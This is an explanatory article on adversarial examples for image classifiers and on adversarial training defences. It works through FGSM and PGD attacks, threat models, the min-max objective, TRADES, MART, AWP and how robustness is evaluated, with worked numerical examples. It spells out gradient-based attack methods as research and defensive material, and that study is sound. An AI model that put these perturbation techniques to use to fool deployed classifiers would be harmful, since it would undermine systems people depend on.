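# Adversarial training as a defence against adversarial examples: methods, guarantees and costs

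## What are adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Usually, an attacker takes a photograph that the model labels correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The model then gives the photograph a different label, often with high confidence. In adversarial training, engineers defend against this by creating such inputs during training and teaching the model to classify them correctly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but malware detectors, spam filters and voice assistants have the same weakness.

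### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values, $x$, and returns a score for each class, such as cat, truck or frog. It predicts the class with the highest score. The scores also depend on the function's parameters, $\theta$, which in a neural network are mostly the weights on its connections. The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is near zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

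Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed a little, and then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss. One backward pass through the network gives the direction for every pixel, so attacks take little computation.

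Research on adversarial examples often uses the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The usual version of ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and most networks process them at 224 by 224 pixels. The networks studied are often convolutional networks or vision transformers (ViTs). Convolutional networks, which include ResNets and the wider WideResNets, slide small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position. A ViT cuts the image into square tokens and relates them through attention, a learned weighting of how much each token draws on every other.

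### The discovery

Researchers had studied ways to evade spam filters since at least 2004. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" and reported the surprising finding that state-of-the-art deep networks had them everywhere. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that made the network label $x + r$ as $l$ while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label.

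"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that tiny changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, and this held for every network and image tested. AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

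Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than changes chosen to mislead it. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Chosen changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reports the odd finding that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks were each trained on a different half of the MNIST training set. Images altered to fool the first gave the second an error rate of only 5.9%, but scaling up the same changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised it to 43%. Random noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7%, so the weakness is not just an accident of one training run. The paper tentatively suggests that adversarial examples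 sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the input space, like the rational numbers among the reals.

### The linear explanation

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for something much simpler. Take a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w^\top x$. Add a change $\eta$ and the score becomes

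$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta .$$

If the attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$, they raise the score most by changing every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives the perturbation $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the score therefore grows with the size of the image, even though no single value changes by more than $\epsilon$.

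A 224 by 224 colour image has $n = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. Suppose every weight in a linear model has size 0.01 and the attacker may change each value by 8/255. If the attacker chooses the sign of each change to match the sign of its weight, the score moves by $0.01 \times 8/255 \times 150{,}528 \approx 47$. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the shift typically grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so the score moves by only about $0.01 \times 8/255 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.12$. In a two-class logistic model, which converts the score to a probability, a score of 5 already means more than 99% confidence, so a shift of 47 can reverse even a very confident prediction, while a shift of 0.12 has little effect. The weight of 0.01 is only an illustration, but the ratio between the two shifts, $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$, does not depend on it.

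Neural networks are not linear, of course. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that they are close enough, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. The common ReLU unit, for instance, passes positive inputs through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If this is right, then a single step that treats the whole network as linear should already be a good attack:

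$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

They named this the fast gradient sign method. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, it gave a network on MNIST an error rate of 89.4%, at an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but people still read the digits easily. They also measured the network's scores along the attack direction and found them close to piecewise linear, with wrong answers filling broad continuous regions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. It also helps explain why they transfer between networks. If two networks learn roughly similar weights from the same task, a direction that causes errors in one will tend to cause errors in the other.

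### Other explanations

The linear account explains why a small change can have a large effect, but it explains less about which directions a trained network is sensitive to, and why. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these directions correspond to patterns in images that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Training only for accuracy does not penalise a network for relying on these patterns.

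In one experiment, researchers took CIFAR-10 training images, picked a new label for each at random, altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it the new label, and stored it under that label. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them scored 63.3% on the original, unaltered test images, against 95.3% with normal training and about 10% for guessing. The researchers also tried assigning new labels by a fixed rule, with every image of one class getting the label of one particular other class. The visible content then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but the network still scored 43.7%. The tiny alterations must therefore carry information that holds for ordinary photographs.

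Such brittle patterns can't explain every adversarial example either. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated examples that use these patterns from those that exploit a quirk of one particular set of weights. They deliberately made some adversarial examples that did not fool other copies of the same network, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. About 86% of these examples returned to their original label, compared with 4.5% of those from a standard attack. Quirks accounted for a sizeable share of successful attacks when the attacker could make only very small changes, but brittle patterns dominated when larger changes were allowed.

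Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that untrained networks can also have adversarial examples. In a convolutional network with random weights, one gradient step of length around $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is very likely to flip a two-class answer, where $d$ is the number of input values. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth units, so it does not cover ReLU. The intuition comes from a linear model whose weights form a random vector of length one. Its score for an image $x$ is typically only about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, so a step of about that length along the weight vector is enough to change the score's sign. High dimension is therefore enough to produce adversarial examples, even without brittle patterns learned from training data.

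Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose another cause, inside the network. A layer often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap, and changing one concept also affects others. In small artificial networks, they calculated the best attack from this overlap, and the attacks found by gradient search closely matched it (cosine similarity of 0.92 or more, where 1 is a perfect match). They present the overlap as a sufficient cause but not a necessary one. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists more causes, including weight matrices that stretch some directions too much and the geometry of decision boundaries. These accounts are mostly compatible. The account by Ilyas and colleagues has the most direct consequence for defence,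 because a network that must ignore brittle patterns loses information that helps it on ordinary images.

### What the attacker may do

Calling a model robust means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). They treat the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one no experiment could show that the defence had failed.

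For images, researchers usually limit the attacker by a norm, a measure of the size of the change $\delta$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size they allow. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the l2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, and the ImageNet budget at 4/255 in l-infinity. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different changes. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of 1.74, far over the l2 budget. Changing a single value by half the brightness range stays within the l2 budget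 but breaks the l-infinity one.

Small budgets are meant to ensure that no allowed change alters the correct label, but real attackers need not respect them. In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in one small region to any values but cannot touch the rest, as with a sticker on a road sign. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers only about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, but the change can be very large in both norms. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attackers are a poor match for real threats, but they defend testing against them because a model that fails these tests will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. The converse does not hold, so a good score at 8/255 is not evidence that a model can resist patch attacks.

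A white-box attacker has the full model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. Black-box attackers lack this access. Some query the model and observe its outputs, while others build a substitute model, attack that, and rely on the attack transferring to the original. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, a 2024 survey, reserves "black-box" for the second group, on the view that queries already give partial knowledge. Researchers normally test defences against white-box attackers because full access allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

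### Distribution shift

Classifiers also fail under distribution shift, a difference between training and test data that no attacker chose, such as blur, snow, or drawings in place of photographs. Researchers measure robustness to distribution shift as an average. Croce and colleagues, for example, average accuracy on corrupted images over types and severities of corruption.

Adversarial robustness concerns a system's worst-case performance, which an average can hide completely. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but a competent attacker searches specifically for an input that causes one.

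### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change, but computing that exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. The measured figure is an upper bound on this ideal, because a stronger attack might succeed where the stated one failed. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer, so it is a lower bound on the same ideal.

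A small five-layer CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 44.73% on clean images and 32.64% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's fixed set of four attacks. Its certified accuracy is 32.24%. Its true worst-case accuracy at 8/255 must lie between the certified and AutoAttack figures. The gap is rarely this narrow, because proofs often establish much less robustness than a network actually has, especially if the network was not trained for certification.

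An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network 28 layers deep, is at the bottom of the same leaderboard. It has no defence, and it classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A network of the same architecture, adversarially trained with the help of 20 million synthetic images, classifies 92.44% correctly when the images are clean and 67.31% under the same attack.

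## How is a network trained on adversarial inputs?

Ordinary training lowers a network's loss on unaltered training images. In adversarial training, an attack first alters each image to raise the loss as far as the budget allows. The training step then lowers the loss on the altered image, which keeps its original label. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on fast gradient sign examples in 2014, but nearly all current methods build on a version of adversarial training from 2017.

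### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as every $\delta$ with an l-infinity norm of at most 8/255. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change with the highest loss while the weights are fixed. The outer minimisation is the problem of finding the weights that minimise the average of this worst loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Statisticians have worked with problems of this form since Abraham Wald's papers of the 1930s and 1940s.

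This formulation makes clear what success would mean. When the cross-entropy loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half and therefore predicts it. If the highest loss over all allowed changes to an image is below 0.69, none of those changes can make the network misclassify it. In practice, training can only use the highest loss that an attack finds, so a low training loss is evidence of robustness but does not prove it.

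### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates the inner search with a single full-size step, $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$. A network's loss surface bends, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide by the end of a long step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

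$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves the image back to the nearest point in the allowed set. The attack is called projected gradient descent, even though it increases the loss, because it is descent on the negative of the loss. With an l-infinity budget, projection clips any pixel value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit, and also keeps it within the valid brightness range.

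Suppose a pixel has the value 100 out of 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. PGD usually starts from a random point in the allowed set, so this pixel might start at 103. If the loss gradient for this pixel stays positive, the value rises to 105, then 107, then stops at the upper limit of 108. Ten steps can move a pixel by up to 20 in total, which is enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16.

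### How close does PGD get to the worst case?

The loss around an image has many separate peaks, and PGD could easily stop at a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. In a related measurement, the peaks were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed set, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other.

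So PGD reaches many different peaks of about the same height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD should resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient methods rarely find them. The experiment also covers very few images, so I would treat the conjecture as a reason to train with PGD, not as a security guarantee.

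Another problem is that PGD maximises the loss, and a high loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Cevher's lecture slides, *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, give an example with four classes, where the correct class is dog. One perturbation produces probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, which fools the classifier. Another produces 0.26 for dog and at most 0.25 for each of the other classes, which does not. The cross-entropy loss is 0.71 in the first case and 1.35 in the second, so an attack that maximises the loss would choose the second perturbation, even though it fails. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue for this kind of reason that the attacker and the trainer should optimise different quantities, though standard practice still uses the same loss for both.

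### The training loop

For CIFAR-10, a typical training run repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of 128 images and apply the usual random crops and flips.
2. Add a random change within the budget to each image.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take ten PGD steps of size 2/255, projecting back to the budget of 8/255 after each.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
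5. Change the weights by one gradient step that lowers this loss.
6. Discard the altered images and draw the next batch.

The altered images have to be generated anew each time because they exploit the network's current weights. An image that fooled the network earlier in training may no longer work, while a different change to the same image does. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, since each image gets a new random start whenever it comes up again.

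These settings have changed little. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Two 2026 papers, *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues) and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues), used ten steps of that size. Both use about 100 passes through the data with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and cutting it tenfold twice near the end. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, so training takes about ten times as much computing as usual. Researchers have therefore worked on single-step versions that need less computing.

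The loop can also be used with models other than image classifiers. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists uses with graph networks, transformers and diffusion models, and in tasks from malware detection to speech synthesis. Words cannot be changed by a small fraction, so for language models researchers often perturb the embeddings instead, the vectors that represent words inside the model.

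### One update by hand

A full update is easy to follow in a logistic model with two inputs. The model's score is $s = w^\top x$, and it assigns the label $+1$ a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Let the weights be $w = (2, -1)$, the input $x = (0.5, 0.5)$, the correct label $+1$ and the l-infinity budget 0.25.

On the clean input, the score is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. This is positive, so the model classifies the input correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.62.

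The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $-(1-p)\,w$, which has signs $(-, +)$. The attacker therefore lowers the first value by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25, giving $(0.25, 0.75)$. The score falls to $2 \times 0.25 - 1 \times 0.75 = -0.25$ and the probability to 0.44, so the model now misclassifies the input. Because the model is linear, no other change within the budget raises the loss more.

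The gradient with respect to the weights, at the attacked input, is

$$-(1 - 0.438) \times (0.25, 0.75) \approx (-0.14, -0.42).$$

A step at learning rate 1 subtracts this and gives weights of about $(2.14, -0.58)$. The weights keep their signs, so the worst input is still $(0.25, 0.75)$, but its score is now $2.14 \times 0.25 - 0.58 \times 0.75 \approx +0.10$. The model now classifies this worst input correctly, so no allowed change to the original input can cause a misclassification.

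An ordinary training step on the clean input would have given weights of about $(2.19, -0.81)$. The clean score would have risen to 0.69, but the worst-case score would have been $-0.06$, which is still wrong. The attack lowers the score by $\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, which was 0.75 at the start. The ordinary step leaves this reduction unchanged because it enlarges one weight by as much as it shrinks the other. The adversarial step shrinks the second weight much more, since the attacker has made the second input value large, and the reduction falls to 0.68. In a linear model, adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small total size.

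### Is this the right gradient?

The outer problem is to lower the worst-case loss, $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. The loop computes a gradient at one fixed altered image, but the worst image may change when the weights change. It therefore isn't obvious that a step that lowers the loss on the old worst image also lowers $\phi$.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, covers this case. If $S$ is closed and bounded, the loss has a continuous gradient in the weights, and exactly one change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

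$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

Intuitively, a small change in the weights may shift the best perturbation slightly, but because $\delta^*$ already maximizes the loss, this shift adds almost nothing to the loss. The trainer can therefore ignore it to first order. In the worked example, the worst input did not move at all.

Real networks break these assumptions. ReLU units and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small region) put kinks in the loss, so its gradient is not continuous. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only local peaks, so the theorem does not strictly apply, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). Mądry and colleagues argued that one can restrict $S$ to a smaller region in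 which the local peak is the highest point. The theorem then applies to an attacker confined to that region. This result is weaker, but training still makes progress against one real adversarial example.

A more serious difficulty arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. In a corollary to the theorem, Mądry and colleagues claimed that stepping against the gradient at any one of them still lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). The original proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, then assumes that moving the opposite way lowers it. At a kink, both directions can raise it. Cevher's simplest illustration is $\max_{\delta \in [-1,1]} \theta\delta = |\theta|$ at $\theta = 0$, where every $\delta$ attains the maximum.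 Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, but a step in the direction $-1$ makes $|\theta|$ larger.

That example starts at the minimum, where no step could help, but the same thing can happen when a good step exists. Suppose two perturbations tie, and their losses have gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ with respect to the network's weights. A small step of size $\eta$ against the first gradient lowers the first loss by $10\eta$ but raises the second by $2\eta$, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step in the direction $(0, -1)$ lowers both. Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds such steps by generating several adversarial examples per image and taking a suitable weighted average of their gradients. Here, one quarter of the first gradient plus three quarters of the second gives $(0, 1)$, and the step goes against it. *Extreme Miscalibration and the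 Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts the method to language models.

Near-ties are probably common, since the 100,000 restarts reached many distant peaks of almost equal height and Cevher shows similar measurements. The practical harm seems small, though. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and more steadily. But PGD training still gave better results for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a standard layer that rescales activations), and most networks in use have both. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why.

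Even with correct gradients, alternating between attack and update might not converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that it can fail to converge for a linear classifier when each side responds optimally to the other's last move, even though a robust solution exists. *AT-Field* (2026) proves that updates from different batches can make the weights cycle. Mądry and colleagues, however, found that the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily throughout training. The method has a good theoretical motivation, but its supporting theory includes an incorrect corollary, so the case for it rests mostly on its long record of working in practice.

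### What the first experiments found

Mądry and colleagues trained two versions of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. They trained each version on ordinary images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
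|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The networks in the FGSM rows do better on FGSM examples than on clean images, even though FGSM examples are meant to be harder. FGSM produces such a narrow set of changes that a network can learn to recognise them, and because the attack uses the correct label, the changes can reveal that label. This is known as label leaking. The training gave the networks no useful protection against other attacks, and PGD reduced the accuracy of both to 0%. With smaller budgets the loss is closer to linear, so FGSM finds examples close to those PGD would find, and training on them works better.

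PGD training gave the wide network a robust accuracy of 45.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. When the attacker had no access to the weights and used examples made on an independently trained copy, the network classified 64.2% correctly. When the examples were made on a copy with no defence, it classified 86.0% correctly, almost the same as on clean images.

Network size mattered more for robust training than for ordinary training. Widening the network raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points with ordinary training and by 7.9 points with PGD training. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a convolutional network with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling it. The smallest networks could learn the digits from ordinary images, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same digit for every image. Mądry and colleagues argue that a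 simple boundary may separate the training images, but separating the whole box of allowed changes around each image requires a more complicated one, which a small network cannot represent.

The best MNIST results look much better than those on CIFAR-10. A network trained with 40 PGD steps and perturbations of up to 0.3 of the brightness range classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under a 100-step PGD attack with 20 restarts. An ordinary network scored 6.4% under FGSM alone. The robust network's weights suggest that this success owes a lot to the dataset. The network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters acted as thresholds, setting faint pixels to zero and so removing small changes to a dark background. Thresholds lose little information on MNIST because its digits are almost entirely black and white, but colour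 photographs contain many intermediate values. Even on MNIST, thresholds were not enough on their own. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

### TRADES

Standard adversarial training shows the network only altered images and gives no direct control over how much clean accuracy it gives up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the errors into two kinds:

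$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}.$$

The natural error, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}$, is 100% minus the clean accuracy, and the robust error, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}$, is 100% minus the true worst-case accuracy. The boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$, is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across it. The wide PGD-trained network above has a natural error of 12.7%, and 20-step PGD shows that its robust error is at least 54.2%. Its boundary error is therefore at least 41.5%, which means that most of its robust error comes from images that it classifies correctly when they are not perturbed.

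Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced each kind with a smooth quantity. The resulting method, TRADES, minimises

$$L\left(f(x), y\right) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right),$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and $x'$ ranges over the images within the budget. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving the same answer on the clean image and its altered version, whatever that answer is, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance. (Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$.)

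This also changes the attack, because PGD now searches for the image on which the network's predictions differ most from those on the original, without using the label. At the original image, that difference and its gradient are both zero, so PGD could not move from there. Zhang and colleagues therefore start the search from the original image with a tiny amount of random noise added. The second term needs no labels, so one can also compute it on unlabelled images.

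For two-class problems, Zhang and colleagues proved that a closely related sum of terms is an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all data distributions. The version for ten or more classes uses the same idea but lacks the same proof.

Raising $\beta$ trades clean accuracy for robustness, as intended. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gave 91.3% clean accuracy and 26.5% accuracy under PGD. A $\beta$ of 1 gave 87.0% and 44.7%, and a $\beta$ of 5 gave 81.7% and 50.6%. Going from 0.1 to 1 therefore raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3, while going from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only about 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2% over the same range. The reason for the trade-off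 is disputed.

On a larger network with $\beta = 6$, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under 20-step PGD, against 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. An entry based on TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, out of about 2,000 submissions. The gain of nearly ten points under PGD probably overstates the difference between the two objectives. Wang and colleagues retrained networks with both in 2026, kept the best checkpoint from each run, and tested them with AutoAttack. With a WideResNet-28-10, TRADES scored 51.9% and standard adversarial training 51.0%, but TRADES had 2.1 points less clean accuracy. With modern settings, TRADES mostly changes the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

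### Later changes to the loss and the loop

In TRADES, the term that pulls the predictions on the clean and altered images together has the same weight for every image. MART, a method from 2020, multiplies this term by $1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class on the clean image, so the term counts most for images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about. MART also computes the label loss on the altered image, as standard adversarial training does, and adds a penalty on the probability of the most likely wrong class.

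In Wang and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MART scored highest of the established methods under 10-step PGD, with 53.6% compared with 51.8% for standard adversarial training. This advantage disappeared under AutoAttack, where both scored 46.7%, and MART's clean accuracy was five points lower.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) addresses robust overfitting, in which the loss on altered training images keeps falling during adversarial training but the loss on altered test images eventually starts to rise. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) found that networks generalise better when their robust loss is flat, meaning that it changes little when the weights change a little. They also found that flatness drops sharply as overfitting sets in, and that stopping training early preserves it.

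In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu, Xia and Wang build flatness into the loop. Once PGD has altered the images, AWP also moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the adversarial loss most. Training computes the gradient at these worsened weights, then removes the perturbation and applies the update. The result is a second worst-case search, over weights instead of pixels:

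$$\min_w \max_{v \in V} \rho(w + v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|,$$

where $\rho$ is the adversarial loss, $w_l$ and $v_l$ are the weights and the perturbation in layer $l$, and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The limit is relative to each layer because a change that is trivial for a layer with large weights could wreck one with small weights. In figures that Wang and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, AWP reaches 81.1% clean accuracy and 50.1% under AutoAttack on a PreActResNet-18. That is over three points more robust accuracy than they measured for standard adversarial training on the closely related ResNet-18.

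Robust Alignment, the 2026 method of Wang and colleagues, weakens the attack on "boundary samples", training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make it misclassify. Researchers disagreed about whether training should put more or less emphasis on these images. Wang and colleagues found that attacking them at full strength, at a tenth of it or not at all gave almost the same robustness, but that a mild attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images badly damaged robustness. The method therefore attacks boundary samples with a budget of 0.8/255 and all other images with the full 8/255.

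Wang and colleagues also add a term to the loss. They make two randomly cropped and flipped versions of an image, attack both, and blend the results. The term trains the network so that its prediction on the blend matches the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked versions. The aim is that when an image moves part of the way towards its adversarial version, the network's internal representation moves by the same proportion, as long as the final label stays the same. Standard adversarial training instead teaches the network to give the same answer for every altered version, which they believe makes the decision boundary needlessly complicated.

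With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Robust Alignment scores 83.7% on clean images and 47.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for standard adversarial training. Encouragingly, both figures rise, whereas most methods trade one for the other. But Robust Alignment beats the best rival on each measure by less than 0.3 points, which is about the variation between runs. It also falls behind on some larger tests. With a WideResNet-28-10 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, TRADES has 1.8 points higher clean accuracy, although Robust Alignment is more robust. The baseline is also uncertain. Gonçalves and colleagues, with nearly the same settings, report 85.0% and 44.3% for standard adversarial training with a ResNet-18. These results differ from the baseline above by more than Robust Alignment's do.

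Gonçalves and colleagues instead modify the network, adding a small module that learns to rescale its internal activations. On CIFAR-10 this raises accuracy from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack. As with MART, most of the gain disappears when the attack is stronger than the one used in training.

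## How is the robustness of a trained network measured?

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. A successful attack shows that the network can be fooled, since anyone can feed it the altered image and see the wrong answer. If the attack fails, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because it may have missed an adversarial example.

Attacks often miss adversarial examples that exist. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM had high accuracy under FGSM but 0% under PGD. Many later defences also had adversarial examples that their designers' tests had missed, even though those tests used PGD or a similar attack.

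### Obfuscated gradients

Attacks like PGD rely on a gradient that leads towards higher loss, so a defence can make them fail by removing that gradient, even though the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were presented as resistant to white-box attacks but came without proofs. Seven relied on obfuscating gradients in this way. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the original papers' threat models.

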